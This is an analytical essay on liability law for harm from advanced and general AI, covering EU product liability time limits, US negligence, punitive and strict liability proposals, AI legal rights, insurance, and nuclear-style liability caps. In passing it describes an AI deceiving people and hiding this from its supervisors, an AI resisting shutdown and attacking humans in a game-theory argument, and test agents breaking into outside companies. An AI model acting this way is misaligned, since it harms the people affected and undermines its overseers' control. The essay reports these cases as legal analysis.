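The directive gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The final deadline, or long-stop, is ten years, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear and this prevented her from suing within ten.

Suppose a company puts a general-purpose model on the EU market on 1 February 2027, and people use it to run their home heating and ventilation. The model has a weakness that nobody can find without general AI. In the year general AI arrives, criminals use it to find the weakness, take over the model and start fires. The criminals' involvement does not reduce the company's liability for the defect. Assume for now that the company has never substantially modified the model and cannot use the development-risk defence.

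The table also includes people whom the model exposed to harmful fumes in its first year and whose lung disease appears only in the year general AI arrives.

| General AI arrives | Age of model | People hurt in the fires | People with slow lung disease | Commission reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | Can sue until February 2037 at the latest | Can sue until February 2037 at the latest | None |
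| 2040 | 13 years | Too late | Can sue until February 2052 at the latest | Two, with a third due that December |
| 2060 | 33 years | Too late | Too late | Six, with a seventh due that December |

The three-year limit can end a claim before the long-stop does. Someone hurt in 2028 who has all the necessary information in 2029 must sue by 2032. Someone who only gets that information in January 2036 would have until January 2039 under the three-year limit, but the long-stop ends the claim in February 2037.

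The 25-year period does not seem to help people hurt in the 2040 fires. They could not sue within ten years because they had not yet been hurt, not because their injuries were slow to appear. They might still sue for negligence under national law, but they would have to prove fault. They could also have a claim against the developer of the general AI that the criminals used, if that system was defective too. If it went on sale in 2040, the ten-year period for that claim would run until 2050.

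The ten-year long-stop is therefore much more useful if general AI arrives early. The chance that general AI will arrive before the 2027 model's ten years are over is about 55% on Alexander's probabilities and below 20% on the LEAP panel's forecast.

The example also assumes that the model is one product with one starting date. For a car, the period starts when that particular car goes on the market. The directive does not settle whether millions of customers who use a model on one company's servers are using the same product. If each new customer received a new product, someone who subscribed in 2035 could still sue in 2040.

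### How an update can restart the clock

A substantial modification turns the model into what the law treats as a new product, with a new ten-year period. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. If they don't, a change must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
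- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose the company releases an update in March 2033 that lets the model direct household robots, a use its 2027 risk assessment had not considered. The update would probably count as substantial because it gives the model a new purpose and creates new dangers. The ten-year period would then restart and run until March 2043, and the period for injuries that are slow to appear would run until March 2058. The people hurt in the fires of 2040 could therefore still sue. A routine security update in 2033 would not help them, because it would not restart the original period.

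If another company substantially modifies a product without the developer's approval and sells the result, it becomes liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not change.

An AI system can also substantially modify itself through continuous learning, and the new period then starts when the change actually happens. This date could be very hard to establish, because a model that learns a little each day may become far more dangerous over three years without changing much on any one day. The manufacturer and the injured person would also have reason to favor different dates.

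Predicting general AI in a risk assessment could shorten the time a company is exposed to claims. Suppose the 2027 risk assessment predicts that later updates will turn the model into general AI. When this happens, the manufacturer can argue that it had foreseen the change, so the modification was not substantial and the old period still applies. A company that never considered general AI could not make this argument. The injured person could reply that the preamble describes substantial modifications more loosely, without requiring them to be unforeseen. But a preamble only helps courts to interpret the articles and cannot override them.

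### Are published forecasts knowledge?

The development-risk defence applies only if no one could have discovered the defect, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge that was accessible. The European Court of Justice considered the same defence under the 1985 directive in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), and a commentary published by BIICL, a London law institute, explains that the accessibility requirement was already implicit in that directive.

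The relevant date is harder to determine. The article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the time the manufacturer controlled it. A manufacturer might argue that the defence applies if the defect was impossible to discover when the product went on the market. One passage of the preamble mentions only the period of control, which suggests that later discoveries count too, but another repeats the article's "or". If later discoveries count, the company in the example could use the defence for fires that started as soon as general AI arrived. It would struggle to use the defence for fires a year later, because by then it could have found the weakness with general AI and removed it with an update.

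Suppose a person hurt in 2028 argues that the company should have known about the danger in February 2027, because the AI Futures Project had published its forecast three months earlier. Three points support her argument. First, the forecast was free to read online. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* notes that much more knowledge is accessible now that finding a Chinese journal article takes seconds, when it once meant visiting a library or ordering a copy. Second, the company cannot defend itself by saying that most researchers expected general AI later, because the test is the most advanced knowledge, not the most common opinion. Third, a forecast that very capable AI may arrive within a year gives a developer a reason to test its product against much stronger attacks.

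The company can reply that a forecast is a guess about the future, while the defence concerns a defect that already exists. Knowing that general AI might arrive in 2027 does not help an engineer find a specific weakness in a model. Published dates for a 50% chance of general AI also range from before 2030 to after 2100. If every forecast counted as knowledge, a court could always pick the one that turned out to be right, and the defence would almost never succeed. The EU kept the defence and gave countries a separate way to remove it, so it presumably expected the defence to succeed sometimes.

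The company has the better argument about forecasts that give only a date. The injured person's case would be much stronger if researchers had published a description of the weakness or a test that could reveal it, and even a single paper might then be enough. Forecasts could help her more at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the product was defective. Courts have to consider what safety the public was entitled to expect and how other products might foreseeably affect the product when people use them together. A court could decide that a model sold for use in homes in 2027 should have had stronger protection because many experts expected much more capable AI soon. Foreseeability is more central to American negligence law.

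Courts have had few chances to work out the limits of the defence. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, studied the defence for the European Commission under a 2002 contract and found that its use in Europe was still rather limited. AI cases under the directive could make it much more common.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that some AI systems can cause harm that nobody could foresee in the legal sense. They oppose strict liability for such harm because they think it would punish developers too harshly and discourage innovation. They instead propose a guarantee fund, financed at least partly by the AI industry. A fund would pay the people hurt in 2028 without anyone having to decide whether a forecast counts as knowledge. But if every company paid the same amount, a careless developer would have less reason to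 make its product safer.

### How long the law took

These dates, mostly from EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, give the lead time of the new product rules:

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 28 September 2022 | – |
| Signature | 23 October 2024 | 2 years 1 month |
| Entry into force | 8 December 2024 | 2 years 2 months |
| Deadline for national laws and start of application | 9 December 2026 | 4 years 2 months |
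| First Commission review due | 9 December 2030 | 8 years 2 months |

These rules first apply nearly ten years after the Parliament requested them in 2017. The Parliament wanted to prepare for the period 10 to 15 years after its request, which begins just two months after the rules first apply.

Four years and two months is fairly quick. The 1985 directive took nine years from the Commission's first draft to adoption, and the AI Liability Directive was never adopted. The time can also be longer in individual countries, because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (1992), France still had not put the 1985 directive into national law in December 1992, more than seven years after its adoption.

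Some countries were also slow this time. Jones Day found in June 2026 that only Hungary had adopted its national law, while ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although the government said it would be on time.

Britain is at an earlier stage. Its Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate. If the AI Futures forecast is right, a superhuman AI researcher could exist before the government decides.

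The EU's scheduled reviews are also unlikely to change the law in time if general AI arrives early. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and then every five years. Each review produces only a report, and any change to the law would need a new proposal. If the Commission made a proposal on the day of the first review and the process took as long as it did for the current directive, the new rules would apply in February 2035, after Alexander's 50% date of 2034 but well before the AI Impacts date of 2042. On the same assumptions, a proposal after the second review would lead to new rules in February 2040. The 1985 directive also required a report every five years, but the EU did not replace it until 2024.

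National governments can change one part of the rules faster. They may remove the development-risk defence for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest, but they must notify the Commission and then wait up to six months for its opinion. A government convinced in 2027 that general AI was close could use this power for general-purpose models without waiting for the first review. People harmed by those models could then claim compensation even if nobody could have discovered the defect.

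## American tort law and proposals for general AI

The European directive has no American counterpart. Americans harmed by an AI system mostly have to rely on tort law, the rules that let an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Judges made most of these rules case by case, and the rules differ from state to state. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product, a classification that would bring in stricter rules.

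### How a negligence claim would run

Suppose a company tests a new model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a gap in the company's security and damages machines around the world. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, use this example to show that a developer could already be liable under existing law. The owner of a damaged machine would have to prove four things:

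- The company owed her a duty of care. This is usually the easy part, because everyone has a duty to avoid injuring people or damaging property that their activities foreseeably put at risk.
- The company breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care. Courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of this.
- The breach caused the damage. This can be hard to prove, because the victim of a theft may never learn that the thief used AI.
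- The harm was foreseeable. If a criminal misuses a model in a way the developer could not have foreseen, the developer usually escapes liability.

Claimants may struggle to prove a breach without access to the company's records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety testing makes it hard to establish who is liable, and calls for developers to keep standard safety documentation.

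The worm case is fairly simple because the worm damages property. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan notes that a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against anyone. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to cover actions by AI agents that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, so that the claimant could reach trial without evidence from inside the company.

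### What a reasonable developer would expect

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from many AI experts and the companies themselves make serious misuse look foreseeable. They add that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

The expected arrival date of general AI can also affect which precautions were reasonable. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test called the Hand formula after Judge Learned Hand. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to protect a model against attacks by general AI. If general AI arrives while customers still use the model, there is a one in ten chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is therefore $100 million multiplied by the chance that general AI arrives during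 that period. The precaution is worth its cost if that chance is above 20%.

If the company plans to retire the model at the end of 2030, Alexander's probabilities give about a 36% chance that general AI will have arrived by then, so it would be careless to leave out the precaution. On the LEAP panel's forecast, the chance does not reach 20% until 2039, so leaving it out would be reasonable. A jury would not calculate this so precisely, and the one-in-ten figure is also a guess. Still, two careful companies could make opposite decisions about whether to spend the same $20 million only because they trust different forecasts.

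An American developer can point to what most experts believed, an argument that would not help it much under the European development-risk defence. But its own executives' public predictions may have undermined that argument. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, opens with two such predictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts that general AI will exist before 2029, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sees a 50% chance of it by 2030. A company whose chief executive predicted general AI before 2029 would have trouble persuading a jury that it was reasonable to plan for its arrival in 2057.

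This gives companies a reason to keep early forecasts out of their records. Ramakrishnan's most serious worry about liability is similar. He expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society relies heavily on them to do. He therefore wants government or independent experts to check how developers handle these risks before anyone is hurt.

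### Whether courts have time to build precedent

Courts usually need a series of cases to settle what reasonable care means for a new technology. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a claim often takes "several years or even decades" to reach final judgment, though they cite no statistics. Most viable claims also end in a settlement, which creates no precedent.

In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about harm to a teenager that was part of the first large group of suits over chatbots. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle it and four related cases. Other companies can learn something from the court's refusal, but no jury decided whether the developer had been careless.

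The table shows how many cases could finish before general AI arrives if the first is filed at the start of 2027 and each new case begins when the previous one ends.

| Forecast of general AI | Five years per case | Ten years per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 (Metaculus) | 0 | 0 |
| 2034 (Alexander) | 1 | 0 |
| 2042 (AI Impacts) | 3 | 1 |
| 2057 (LEAP) | 6 | 3 |

Courts in different states can hear cases at the same time, and early rulings offer some guidance before a final judgment. But if general AI arrives by 2034, American courts will probably have to judge it with rules they developed for other things. That need not be a disaster, because judges have long applied negligence law to new technologies. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* accepts that leaving AI to the courts would be attractive if they resolved disputes expertly and efficiently,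 but warns against relying on them in practice.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. These damages would make companies pay for the risk of enormous accidents. If an AI system killed millions of people, no court could make its developer pay for the harm, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. Companies therefore have too little financial reason to prevent such a disaster.

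In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky new drug. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each suffer a loss of $100,000, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

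Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

The $2 billion award fully covers the risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and to reach judgment before any catastrophe. If the company thinks there is only a one in ten chance of this, its expected punitive damages are $200 million, for a risk that costs society $2 billion. A court could correct for this by making the award ten times larger. But each participant would then receive $200 million, or 2,000 times their loss, and a $20 billion award might bankrupt the company, which is the problem Weil wants to avoid.

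The arrival date of general AI affects that one in ten. If the drug trial goes wrong in 2028 and the case takes five years, the company pays in 2033. If general AI arrives in 2042, the company and its rivals have nine years to respond to the judgment. If general AI causes a catastrophe in 2030, the court never reaches a judgment. The time between AI that misbehaves on a small scale and AI that can cause a catastrophe matters most. The AI Futures Project expects very capable systems to follow soon after a superhuman AI researcher, which could make that period too short for even one lawsuit.

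Weil replies that companies respond to the damages they expect, so a rule can work before any court has applied it. He therefore wants legislatures to enact the rule early. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests announcing both strict liability and the extra damages before the first suitable case. Announcing them early answers the complaint that courts are slow, but it does not address the possibility that no near misses will occur. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his method would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

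Current law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few claimants could prove against an AI developer, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the harm. Weil argues that state courts could change these rules themselves. He answers the objection that no jury can estimate a 0.2% risk by arguing that regulators would need a similar estimate, earlier and with less evidence. This is a fair reply, but a jury's mistake could cost one company billions, whereas regulators can correct theirs in the next version of a rule.

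Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil responds to this objection in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would make damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large risk, so that companies gain most from precautions that reduce both. Courts would then have to estimate that link as well as the size of the risk.

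An economic model by Chen and colleagues partly supports Weil. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if it reduces research. But for research aimed at preventing extreme harm, they find that liability cannot produce a fully efficient result and that regulation can do better.

### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

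In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, proposes strict liability for any system that is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Claimants would not have to prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues say American courts are reluctant to add to the short list of activities that carry strict liability. Aguirre wants legislatures to make this change instead.

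Liability would also be joint and several, so a claimant could recover the full amount from any company responsible for the harm. If an AI system does $30 million of damage and its developer is bankrupt, the claimant could collect the full $30 million from the company that hosted the system. The host could then try to recover a share from anyone else responsible. In cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, executives and board members would be personally liable, and the worst cases could lead to criminal penalties. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous training.

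A developer could qualify for a safe harbour, and so return to ordinary negligence rules, by showing that its system is weak, narrow, unable to do much without human control, or safe. Aguirre would also exempt models that use at most a tenth of the computing power allowed by a proposed legal maximum, which is 10²⁷ FLOP for training.

Aguirre believes that general AI is years rather than decades away, and that regulation may take too long. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. He argues that legislatures could clarify liability sooner, because developers are already liable for harm they cause and the law would not need detailed technical standards. This is plausible but not certain, since the EU's AI Liability Directive failed.

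The proposal's computing-power test works best if general AI arrives soon. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition falls 2.5-fold each year. If the requirement for general AI fell at the same rate, it would drop about 100-fold in five years. A model too large for the safe harbour in 2027 could have an equally capable successor that qualifies in 2032. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold or rely on the other tests.

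The main objection to strict liability is that it could stop companies from releasing useful systems. Ramakrishnan points out that developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society but would pay for much of the harm under strict liability. For example, a company might withhold a model that finds security flaws because criminals could misuse it, even if the model would prevent far more attacks than it enabled.

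Weil defends strict liability by arguing that governments can pay for social benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He also argues that negligence rules give a company little reason to look for safety methods beyond those the industry already uses. He is right that this matters for general AI, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. But the subsidies might be too small or go to the wrong projects, in which case Ramakrishnan's concern would remain.

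Aguirre admits that lawsuits take years and rich companies may barely notice the payments, which is why he wants executives to be personally liable. He also thinks liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent very large harms, and his plan uses it mainly while governments set up licensing and safety rules.

### Legal rights for the AI itself

Weil and Aguirre both propose rules that try to influence AI by putting pressure on the people who build it. Salib and Goldstein think such rules will fail once AI can act without human oversight. They define general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They want to give these systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, which corporations already have even though they aren't human.

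Their argument starts from the possibility that an AI has goals its owner does not want. The owner can legally switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI has reason to resist. Each side may then decide to attack before the other does. The numbers below are only illustrative. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for humans and the second is how good it is for the AI.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
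|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Humans attack | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and the AI each get one more point by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each, although peace would have given them 2 each. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help because, as Salib and Goldstein (2024) explain in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, it already expects humans to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would not help much either, because the AI could not trust humans to respect it.

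Contracts could change these payoffs by letting both sides gain from trade. For example, humans might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. If future trade adds two points for each side, peace is worth 4 and a surprise attack is worth 3, so a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. But trade doesn't guarantee peace in this simple version, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gives it 1 instead of 0.

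Salib and Goldstein respond to the objection that an AI with property and contracts could become rich and powerful enough to do more harm. They argue that it would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence, and that the law could forbid it to buy weapons. They expect trade between AI and people to remain valuable for a long time, even if AI becomes better than people at every task. For example, an AI that can earn $1,000 an hour from research would earn more by paying a person less than that to do its bookkeeping than by spending an hour on it.

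This last argument depends on computing power staying scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would not pay a person more than that for the same work. HLMI would by definition be cheaper than human workers at every task. Human labour might still have some value, but possibly too little to prevent conflict.

Salib and Goldstein want lawmakers to begin before general AI arrives, but their proposal does not depend on a particular year. In an earlier draft, they reported that Altman expected general AI in 2025. In the published version, they instead cited his prediction of a date before 2029 and kept the same argument. Lawmakers would have more time to decide on such an unusual change if general AI arrived late. An early arrival would leave courts treating the first general AI as its developer's property.

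Some researchers prefer to give AI systems legal duties without making them legal persons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes "law-following AI", which would refuse to break the law for its user. The law currently places duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI could break it. Legislatures could resolve this before general AI exists. But developers would also have to know how to make an AI obey the law, whereas Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for systems whose goals developers have failed to control.

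### Who pays if the developer cannot

Van der Merwe and colleagues found no clear public evidence of how much liability insurance the leading AI developers have. Since 2025, some insurers have also added AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. When an exclusion applies, the victim still has a claim, but only the company's own money is available to pay it. This matters most when the defendant is a small firm that used someone else's model.

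Insurers have good reason to be careful with AI, because one flaw in a widely used model could cause many losses at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, about ten firms will claim in a typical year and almost never more than 20, so the insurer can safely plan for $200 million in claims. If the firms all use the same model and would all be hit by the same flaw, there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but a $10 billion bill could ruin the insurer.

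Weil would nevertheless require developers to have insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists this among the main parts of his proposal. A developer could release a model only if it bought a policy or set aside enough of its own money. Unlike a future lawsuit, a premium costs the company money at once. Weil rejects the approach of American nuclear law, which limits what the operator has to pay.

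Insurers and legislatures also need forecasts for different periods. An insurer selling a one-year policy for 2028 needs to know the chance that general AI arrives in 2028, if it hasn't arrived before. On Alexander's probabilities, this is about 5%. A legislature that starts work in January 2028 on a law that will apply five years later needs to know the chance that general AI arrives during those five years, which is about 24%. If the forecast changes, the insurer can raise its price the next year, but the legislature may have to start work on another law.

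How far ahead an insurer has to forecast also depends on the policy. Some policies cover claims made during the year, while others cover harm that happens during the year, even if the claim comes much later. With the second kind, the insurer has to estimate how courts will treat an accident years after it happens.

Compulsory insurance would give short-term forecasts much more influence over developers. When the AI Futures Project moved its date from about 2030 to 2027, no developer's legal duties changed. If an insurer had accepted the new date and withdrawn its cover, a developer under Weil's rule might have had to keep its next model off the market. This could usefully delay a dangerous model, but a few insurers could also block a safe one because they trusted a bad forecast.

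### Statutes and bills in late 2026

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let a developer have its AI model certified by an approved private organisation and use the certificate as a defence against certain civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bill changed considerably before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the new law as a voluntary system for independent assessments of AI, starting on 1 January.

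GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the enacted law adds a chapter to the state's Government Code, which suggests that it organises assessments and no longer changes who can sue. Even without a special defence, a developer could offer a good assessment as evidence of reasonable care, and a claimant could use a bad one as evidence against the developer. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

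A Senate committee first approved SB 813 in April 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and the law applies about 20 months later. The European directive's process took four years and two months. The defence against lawsuits in the original California bill would have changed liability most.

Illinois's SB 315 went further on safety duties, but not on compensation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also pay for an independent audit every year. The audits begin in January 2028 at the earliest, which is later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

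Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. The act creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a developer just for breaking it. They could still sue for negligence unless another rule prevents it, and might use the violation as evidence of carelessness. New York's law also expressly bars private suits, but California's 2025 law on advanced AI does not, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

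Another California law, AB 316, bears more directly on general AI. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. Without this rule, that defence might become more persuasive as AI became more independent. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under principles similar to product liability. Other federal proposals would weaken state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state tort law, but Congress could override that law. Unless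 Congress included negligence claims, a federal ban on state AI regulations might not affect them, because negligence law applies to everyone.

### Claims that do not wait for general AI

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies during tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions three companies that Google's Gemini hacked in May and reports that researchers are investigating tens of thousands of other incidents of troubling behaviour. These agents were not general AI by most definitions used in forecasts.

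A company that suffered such an intrusion could already argue negligence. The developer's records might show which agent was responsible and whether its test environment was secure enough. The developer would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because two years earlier van der Merwe and colleagues had described a program escaping from a test. Future claimants will have an even stronger argument, because they can point to real intrusions. A developer has as much reason to secure its tests whether it expects general AI in 2027 or 2057.

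The type of loss could be a bigger problem for the victim. If an agent damaged equipment, ordinary negligence rules would apply. If the victim only had to pay investigators and close its website for a week, the loss might be purely financial, and a court might find that the developer owed the victim no duty to prevent it. Product liability might not help either, because a developer testing a model may not have sold it to anyone.

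Intrusions like these are also the kind of near miss that Weil's proposal depends on. A court applying his rule would ask how much more harm the same behaviour could have caused, and could add damages for that risk. Under current law, the victim would usually have to prove recklessness or malice before a court would consider punitive damages.

The strict liability that Aguirre proposes might already cover such agents. He considers a system highly autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks in the real world without much human supervision, and an agent that breaks into a company on its own fits that description. He counted GPT-4 as highly general, and OpenAI's o3 as matching human experts. A 2026 agent could combine this autonomy, generality and expert-level ability, so if his proposal were law, a court might hold its developer strictly liable while forecasters still disagreed about when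 general AI would arrive.

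## Nuclear liability and rules for an unknown date

The US Congress set liability rules for commercial nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when the industry was just starting and nobody knew how often reactors would fail or how much damage they would do. Several researchers now propose a similar law for AI. A legislature would have to decide when to pass one without knowing when general AI will arrive.

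### How the Price-Anderson Act works

According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, Congress wanted enough money to be available for the victims of a serious accident and wanted private companies to build reactors without fearing ruinous claims. Insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability for a single accident at the combined total of $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 prices).

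In 1975 Congress began to move the government's share onto the industry. If the damage from an accident at one large reactor exceeds its insurance, the owners of all large reactors must contribute. At first they owed at most $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, contributions could reach $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, they covered the whole $560 million, which ended the government's promise to pay for accidents at large reactors.

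The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the more recent amounts:

| Who pays after an accident at a large reactor | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's private insurance | First $60 million | First $500 million |
| All large reactors together | Nothing | Next $15.8 billion |
| The federal government | Next $500 million | Nothing promised |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

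The pool has 95 reactors, and each would pay at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to pay for the rest, and the Act does not say where that money would come from.

Victims of the most serious accidents don't have to prove fault, only that they suffered injury or damage, how much it cost, and that the radioactive release caused it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) dates this strict liability to the original Act, but the NRC explains that Congress added it in 1966 because many states still required proof of fault. Victims can also bring claims against the reactor's operator, even if a supplier caused the accident.

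In 1966 Congress also stopped companies from relying on state time limits during the first ten years after such an accident. It extended that period to 20 years in 1975 and removed the outer limit in 1988, so a victim now has three years to sue after learning of the injury and its cause. An AI law with these time limits would let people sue over a 2027 model that first hurt them in 2040, a suit the European long-stop would bar.

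The only major test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, which was half of the private insurance available. The last lawsuit ended only in 2003. No accident has yet required money from the pool, so nobody knows how well it would work.

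### Expiry dates and renewals

The government's authority to cover new reactors has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly extended. Reactors that already have cover keep it for as long as they operate, so existing reactors stayed in the system when the authority lapsed for a year from 1987 to 1988.

Congress created the pool when it renewed the Act in 1975 and removed the outer time limit in the 1988 renewal. The latest renewal changed much less. Congress had asked the NRC to review the Act by the end of 2021, four years before it was due to expire. The review had to consider the condition of the industry, the availability of insurance and the state of knowledge about safety, according to the NRC's *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

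The NRC recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the rules once companies had started to use new kinds of reactor (law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065, by changing a single number (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). An expiry date gives legislators a chance to improve a law, but they can also postpone the question for decades.

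### Does the cap subsidise risk?

Critics argue that the public bears the cost of any damage above the cap, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) adds that the pool gives operators no reason to consider the particular dangers of their own plants. If an accident at one reactor did $5 billion of damage, insurance would pay $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would split the other $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor responsible would pay the same share as the owner of the safest reactor in the country. That owner would still have a strong reason to be careful, because it would probably lose its reactor.

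In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The office gives the example of an accident that costs $500 billion and happens three times in 100 million years, but that averages only $15,000 a year. Smaller accidents might account for the rest of the estimate, but the office does not say so, and it warns that the estimate is not precise. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that an earlier estimate was four to ten times too high.

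A small average subsidy can still leave victims of a rare disaster without compensation. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC's worst-case estimates for American plants range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The highest is more than three times the present cap. Estimates of the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan range from more than $90 billion to more than $200 billion.

The dispute would be much harder to settle for AI. Engineers can study how a reactor's equipment might fail and estimate how often this would cause a serious radioactive release. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how often an advanced AI system would cause a disaster, so the subsidy from a cap on AI liability could be trivial or enormous.

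### The nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of these rules for developers of the most advanced models. These developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would also have to buy insurance up to a cap.

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so Trout argues that a liability cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available for compensation than unlimited liability. He thinks raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would lead companies to build less AI without making it safer. He also worries that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger, and an insurance premium would make them pay for that danger in advance.

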